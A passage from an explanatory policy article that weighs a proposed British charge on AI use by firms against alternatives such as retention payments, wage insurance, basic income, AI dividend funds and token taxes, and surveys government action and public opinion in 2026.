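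Seamans's objection is weaker for software that completes a questionnaire without help. But a firm can use the same software to bid for more contracts or to cut staff, and a charge on human-equivalent hours would be the same in both cases. Wrongly charging a firm that was bidding for more contracts would cost it little at a rate of 5 percent, but a charge of £953 per questionnaire could stop it from making those bids.

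### Buying time and using it

A delay helps a worker only if something improves before it ends. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate for routine American workers, about 8 percent would move to unaffected jobs during a three-year delay and about 24 percent during a ten-year delay. After three years, the other 92 percent would be in the same position, except for three more years of pay, some of which they could have saved.

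Workers do benefit from that pay, but delaying adoption is an expensive way to provide it. A full-time clerk on the National Living Wage costs an employer about £27,750 a year, and software at the £50 price would do the same work for about £1,300. Keeping the clerk for another year costs the firm about £26,450 more than using the software. That money would cover the clerk's full wage for a year of training and leave almost £1,700 towards the course, although the Treasury would lose about £2,970 in employer national insurance. If AI takes over the new occupation as well, both the training and a delay meant to give people time for it are worth less.

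The case for delay is stronger for people who are just starting out. An office that still recruits trainees gives them experience and contacts, which a benefit payment can't provide. But if a trainee spends three years learning to fill in forms, that experience may lose its value when the charge ends.

An end date would help people plan if they believed it. In 1990, Colombia planned to reduce its import tariffs gradually, but the government feared that opponents would block the later cuts, so it made them all within about two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that workers would have been better off with a slower reform that left a quarter of the original tariff in place after ten years. British ministers would instead worry that the charge would outlast the transition because firms and workers had come to depend on it.

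In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer use a model to find that workers, choosing by majority vote, would permanently tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income. The tax applies to capital in general and is meant to share the gains from automation, so it doesn't depend on slowing adoption.

Radclyffe's charge might also help people more by raising revenue than by delaying adoption. If the software cost £50, a firm that paid the £953 charge would spend £1,003 on the spreadsheet, still a little over £60 less than the clerk costs. The firm would probably replace the clerk anyway, so the charge would cause no delay. But the Treasury would receive £953, exactly what the clerk would have earned, and could spend it on income support or retraining.

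## Other remedies and where British policy stands

Radclyffe said that Britain had no plan ready if the worst forecasts about AI and jobs came true, but many remedies have been proposed. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts the options open to American lawmakers mainly by who would pay. Employers would pay "automation taxes", which include a robot tax and Radclyffe's May proposal. His June version belongs with the taxes on AI companies and their business customers, where Ramzanali also puts token taxes and public ownership. Separate groups cover data centre operators, chip importers and data brokers.

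Other remedies spend public money instead of raising it. Most plans of both kinds would let firms adopt AI as fast as they like, then replace some of the income that workers lose or the tax that the state loses.

### Paying firms to keep their staff

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested incentives for firms to retain workers, along with wage insurance and taxes on AI companies. A retention incentive reduces the cost of employing people instead of raising the cost of using machines, as Radclyffe's charge would. To persuade a firm to keep a clerk who costs £14.23 an hour when software could do the same work for £5, the government would have to pay the firm a little over £9.23 an hour, or about £18,000 a year.

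One clear advantage of the payment over the charge is that it gives firms no reason to send the work abroad. With the payment, the clerk costs the firm less than £5 an hour, and British exporters' costs don't rise.

The drawback is the cost. The state would get back in tax about £6,390 of the £18,000 it paid towards the clerk's job, but only if the job would otherwise have disappeared, and officials can't tell which jobs those are. If a firm would have replaced one of its ten clerks, paying for all ten would cost £180,000 a year to save one job. Britain accepted this kind of waste in the furlough scheme of 2020 and 2021, which paid most of the wages of staff whom firms kept on during the pandemic. Ministers could close that scheme when shops and offices reopened, but with AI there would be no similar point at which to end the payments.

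### Replacing lost income

Wage insurance, which Robert Shiller also favoured, helps people after they have lost a job. Suppose a bookkeeper on £32,000 loses that job to software and finds another on the National Living Wage, at about £24,800. Insurance that covered half the gap would pay about £3,600 a year. It rewards people for taking new work quickly and does not slow the adoption of automation. But a school leaver who has never had a job has no earlier wage to insure, and the British evidence so far points much more to reduced hiring than to dismissals.

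A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would reach that school leaver. It would also spare officials from deciding whether AI caused a job loss. IBTimes UK's *Musk Warned About AI Replacing Jobs, Now UK Prepares Universal Basic Income* repeats a Fortune report that Lord Stockwood, speaking as investment minister, confirmed officials were exploring measures of this kind to help industries "soft-land". He expected to pair any income guarantee with retraining and raised the possibility of taxing large technology firms to pay for it. The word "Prepares" in the headline goes further than Stockwood did.

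A basic income would be hard to fund if automation displaced many workers. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, modelled a British scenario in which half of all workers lose their jobs. The Treasury would lose about £266 billion a year in tax and spend about £450 billion net on a basic income, a shortfall of £716 billion. By the magazine's figures, doubling value added tax to 40 percent and extending it to almost everything would raise another £543 billion, leaving £173 billion unfunded. People living on the basic income would then pay 40 percent tax on food, most of which is untaxed today.

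Radclyffe's charge would not close the gap either. If AI took over full-time hours from half of Britain's workers, about 17 million people, and firms paid £12.71 for each hour, the charge would raise about £420 billion. That is an upper limit, because many of those people work part-time and a charge of that size would stop some firms from switching to AI. The scenario is far beyond anything in the current data, but it shows that a tax on AI large enough to support half the workforce would have to take most of what firms save by using it.

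Progress objects to basic income for a different reason: work gives people purpose, structure and company as well as pay. A basic income doesn't stop anyone from working, but it doesn't create jobs either. Greg Casar's token tax bill in the US Congress comes closer to meeting this objection. Osmonbekov reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A former clerk employed in a nursery would earn a wage and pay tax on it, though not every clerk would want the job or be good at it.

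### Sharing the gains

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, wants the public to own part of the AI industry. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes expanding the government's existing Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund. The new fund would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure or data help a private company succeed. Britain can bargain with grid connections, because data centres need electricity and the grid is full. Byrne complains that firms like Microsoft are getting connection dates of 2033. A company might well give up some shares to be connected in 2028.

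Byrne, unlike Radclyffe, wants AI to spread faster, because British productivity has fallen behind America's. He worries that the country will miss the benefits if people "slow walk" adoption. Evidence to his committee showed that only a quarter of businesses used AI in late 2025, though 44 percent of those with more than 250 employees did. The dividend is partly meant to win over workers who would otherwise resist AI.

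The dividend would be small for a long time. A £500 million fund, the size Rachel Reeves announced in March, would earn £20 million a year at a 4 percent return, or about 36p for each adult in Britain. To pay every adult £100 a year, the fund would need nearly £140 billion. Shares in AI companies could rise much faster than 4 percent a year, but they could also crash.

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund too, to give Americans a stake in growth from AI. Either fund would give ministers a reason not to use Radclyffe's "throttle", because a state that owned shares in AI companies would lose money whenever it slowed their sales.

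Ben Ansell, the Oxford political scientist who warned of a fiscal crisis, is more concerned with lost revenue. In a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, he proposes an international tax on AI tokens. According to The National (2026), the tax would "directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models". Ansell also thinks Britain needs tax reform for reasons that have little to do with AI, mainly the country's ageing population.

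An international token tax would address a weakness in Radclyffe's plan, because an office in Manila that took over a Cardiff company's questionnaires would still pay the tax if both countries applied it. Getting countries to agree would be difficult, above all the United States, where most of the leading suppliers are based. American companies have already won generous treatment under the international minimum tax on profits. Neither a low-rate token tax nor Amodei's taxes on AI companies would do much to slow adoption.

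The American senator Bernie Sanders takes a position closer to Radclyffe's. He wants a robot tax on large companies that replace workers, and would give the proceeds to the people harmed. Byrne notes that he has also called for a halt to new data centres. A halt in America would probably slow AI in Cardiff as well, because British firms buy much of their AI from American suppliers. Those suppliers would have less computing power to sell and could charge more for it. They would keep the extra money, whereas a tax would send it to a government.

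| Remedy | Adoption | Workers' lost income | Lost tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention payments (Amodei) | Slower | Keeps people in work | Saves some, but costs more |
| Wage insurance (Amodei) | Unchanged | Tops up a lower wage | Adds to spending |
| Basic income (Stockwood) | Unchanged | Reaches everyone, even those never hired | Adds a great deal to spending |
| AI dividend fund (Byrne) | Faster, if it works as intended | Small payments at first | Replaces some if the shares do well |
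| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | Unchanged or faster | Depends on the size of the fund | Depends on who receives the returns |
| International token tax (Ansell) | Barely slower at a low rate | Depends on how governments spend it | Replaces some |
| Robot tax (Sanders) | Slower at a high rate | Proceeds go to displaced workers | Little left over for other spending |
| Radclyffe's charge | Slower at a high rate | No spending plan | Replaces some if firms switch and pay |

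Several of these remedies would work better together. Nicole Kobie, in TechFinitive, would combine some form of basic income with Radclyffe's tax, which she sees as a way to ease the shift away from income tax. She compares the problem to replacing the tax on petrol, which Britain faces because electric cars use none. Britain plans to charge their drivers by the mile from 2028, and mileage is easier to measure than a robot's work because cars have mileometers.

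### Who could impose a charge

The Senedd could not introduce Radclyffe's charge by itself. It controls two national taxes, on property purchases and on landfill, and sets part of the income tax that people in Wales pay. It can also create local taxes to fund councils, such as the new levy on overnight visitors. Westminster controls national insurance, corporation tax and VAT.

The Welsh Government can ask for a new tax power, but ministers in London would have to agree, and then the Commons, the Lords and the Senedd would each have to approve the order. The process is slow. The Welsh Government formally asked for the power to tax vacant land in 2020 and was still waiting three years later. A Welsh charge on AI would also be easier to avoid than a tax on land, because a Cardiff firm could move its back office to Bristol.

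The Welsh Government receives half of the £2,443 in income tax on a full-time clerk's pay. If software takes over the clerk's work and the firm's profits rise, the extra corporation tax goes to the UK government. The funding rules reduce Wales's loss when income tax in England falls too, because the Treasury then deducts less from the Welsh grant. Wales would therefore lose out mainly if AI displaced its workers faster than England's.

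In Westminster, only a minister can ask the Commons to approve a new tax. Neil Duncan-Jordan, the MP who asked about taxing AI agents in 2025, can press the question but can't legislate without the government's support. Even a willing chancellor would need time to introduce such a tax. Tax Policy Associates (2026) points out that the "mansion tax" in the 2025 Budget was not especially complex, yet its start date was two and a half years after its announcement.

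Radclyffe's charge is meant to buy time, and a delay that long would defeat its purpose. If ministers had announced it in the October 2026 Budget, firms would first have paid it in April 2029 on the same timetable. If the price of the £5 software had fallen in line with token prices by then, the software would cost less than the clerk even with a £12.71 charge added, so the charge would come too late to protect even the lowest-paid office work.

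Taxes that use existing records can start much sooner. The 2022 windfall tax on North Sea oil and gas companies applied from the day the government announced it, because the companies already calculated their profits for tax. A surcharge on AI companies' profits could start just as quickly, unlike a charge on human-equivalent hours, which nobody records.

### What the government has done

The government's stated aim in spring 2026 was the opposite of Radclyffe's. Nation.Cymru's *Minister plays down job losses* (2026) reported in March that Reeves would commit Britain to "the fastest AI adoption in the G7", and that a Treasury minister had said AI would not cause job losses "overall".

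The AI Economics Institute, which Reeves had announced in March, opened on 8 June, about a month after Radclyffe's interview. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology run it. Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, chairs it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) tasks it with gathering evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and modelling what might happen next. The institute is "not a policy-setting body", so it can't introduce a charge or set its rate.

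The institute could still supply the regular figures on entry-level hiring that an adjustable charge would need. It has taken over an arrangement to use LinkedIn's data, and more than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share information on how they use AI. Companies that volunteer may treat their staff better than average, so tax and payroll records would be more reliable. The institute is to explore with HMRC and the Office for National Statistics what data they could release.

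Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also promised to collaborate. They know more than anyone about which tasks people give to AI, but they would pay much of any token tax, so the institute will need to check their information against other sources. Johnson is sympathetic to part of Radclyffe's case. With Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, he has argued for more equal taxes on hiring people and on buying equipment and software.

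Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and made John Healey chancellor. The National describes the IPPR, which published Ansell's report, as close to Burnham's leadership team. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet. Pasquali (2026), in *Britain has an AI minister*, thinks Narayan should be judged on whether he builds up British AI or subsidises dependence on platforms from outside Europe. That choice also matters for tax, because HMRC can tax the profits of a supplier in Cardiff far more easily than those of one in California.

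The new government continued to promote AI. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to spread AI's opportunities to "every postcode", help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026) put the investment at more than £600 million. Healey's promise not to leave workers behind is close to Radclyffe's concern, but the investment was for expanding AI.

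The Budget on 28 October did little to change how workers are taxed relative to machines. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) "rejects broad-based tax rises", and Healey kept both the full deduction for new machinery and the existing tax rates on employment income. He also left himself £15 billion of room against his main borrowing rule in 2029–30. The state would lose that much in tax if about 2.3 million full-time jobs on the National Living Wage disappeared and nothing replaced the revenue, before counting any benefit payments.

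Job losses among better-paid staff would use up the money sooner. City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* reports that finance and related professional services, where AI can do many of the tasks, generated £110.2 billion in tax in 2024, or 12.3 percent of all receipts. A fall of about a seventh in that tax would use up Healey's £15 billion. But some of it comes from profits, which might rise as AI cuts the wage bill.

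### The Treasury's reported study

*AI Tax* (2026), an article on the website of the law firm Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors, said less than three weeks after the Budget that the Treasury was "reportedly" examining an AI tax. It linked this to an assessment of how automation, job losses and shifting profits could affect revenue. The article is second-hand evidence, and exactly what officials are studying remains unconfirmed. It doesn't establish that the Treasury is considering a charge on human-equivalent hours or any other particular tax base.

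If the article is right, the Treasury is asking how to protect its revenue, not how to slow adoption. Such a study could easily end in higher taxes on profits or a low levy on AI services. The Treasury's interest in profit shifting also makes a charge on hours seem less likely, because such a charge would not stop a company from booking its profits abroad.

CHC's *An AI tax in the UK*, a guide for businesses, calls the British discussion "just theory". It predicts that the idea will surface in Budget submissions, manifestos and party conference speeches over the following one to two years, and that any tax would start narrow and broaden later. It also says Treasury officials are well aware of the main objection, which is that a badly designed tax would discourage investment in technology the country needs.

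By the end of November Burnham was worried about the speed of AI, though for reasons other than jobs. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's AI safety body, warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He responded with principles that included human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called on other countries to support human control of AI.

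Radclyffe's charge would do little about that danger. It would make AI more expensive for British offices, but the systems that worry the institute are being built mostly in American laboratories that sell worldwide. Burnham's plans could matter more for Ansell's token tax. Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, whose leaders endorsed the international minimum tax in 2021. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda, and the G20 would be the right forum for an international tax if he wanted one.

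### What the public thinks

British voters are uneasy about who will gain from AI. Byrne cites polling by the Policy Institute at King's College London from May 2026, the month of Radclyffe's interview, in which 69 percent of the public worried about the economic consequences of job losses from AI. Sixty-five percent thought the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent thought society would share them fairly.

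Those answers suggest that some people may be open to a tax on AI, but they don't measure support for one. Someone who expects investors to take the gains might prefer Byrne's dividend, higher corporation tax or no new policy at all. A YouGov poll comes closer to measuring that support, and according to CHC it shows an "appetite for the taxation of non-human labour amongst workers".

That is CHC's summary, not the wording of YouGov's question, and the wording could change the result a great deal. People might readily agree that a company should pay tax when it replaces staff with AI, but hesitate if the question added that the tax could raise prices or send the work abroad. Workers also have more to gain from such a tax than pensioners or business owners, so their answers can't represent the whole electorate.
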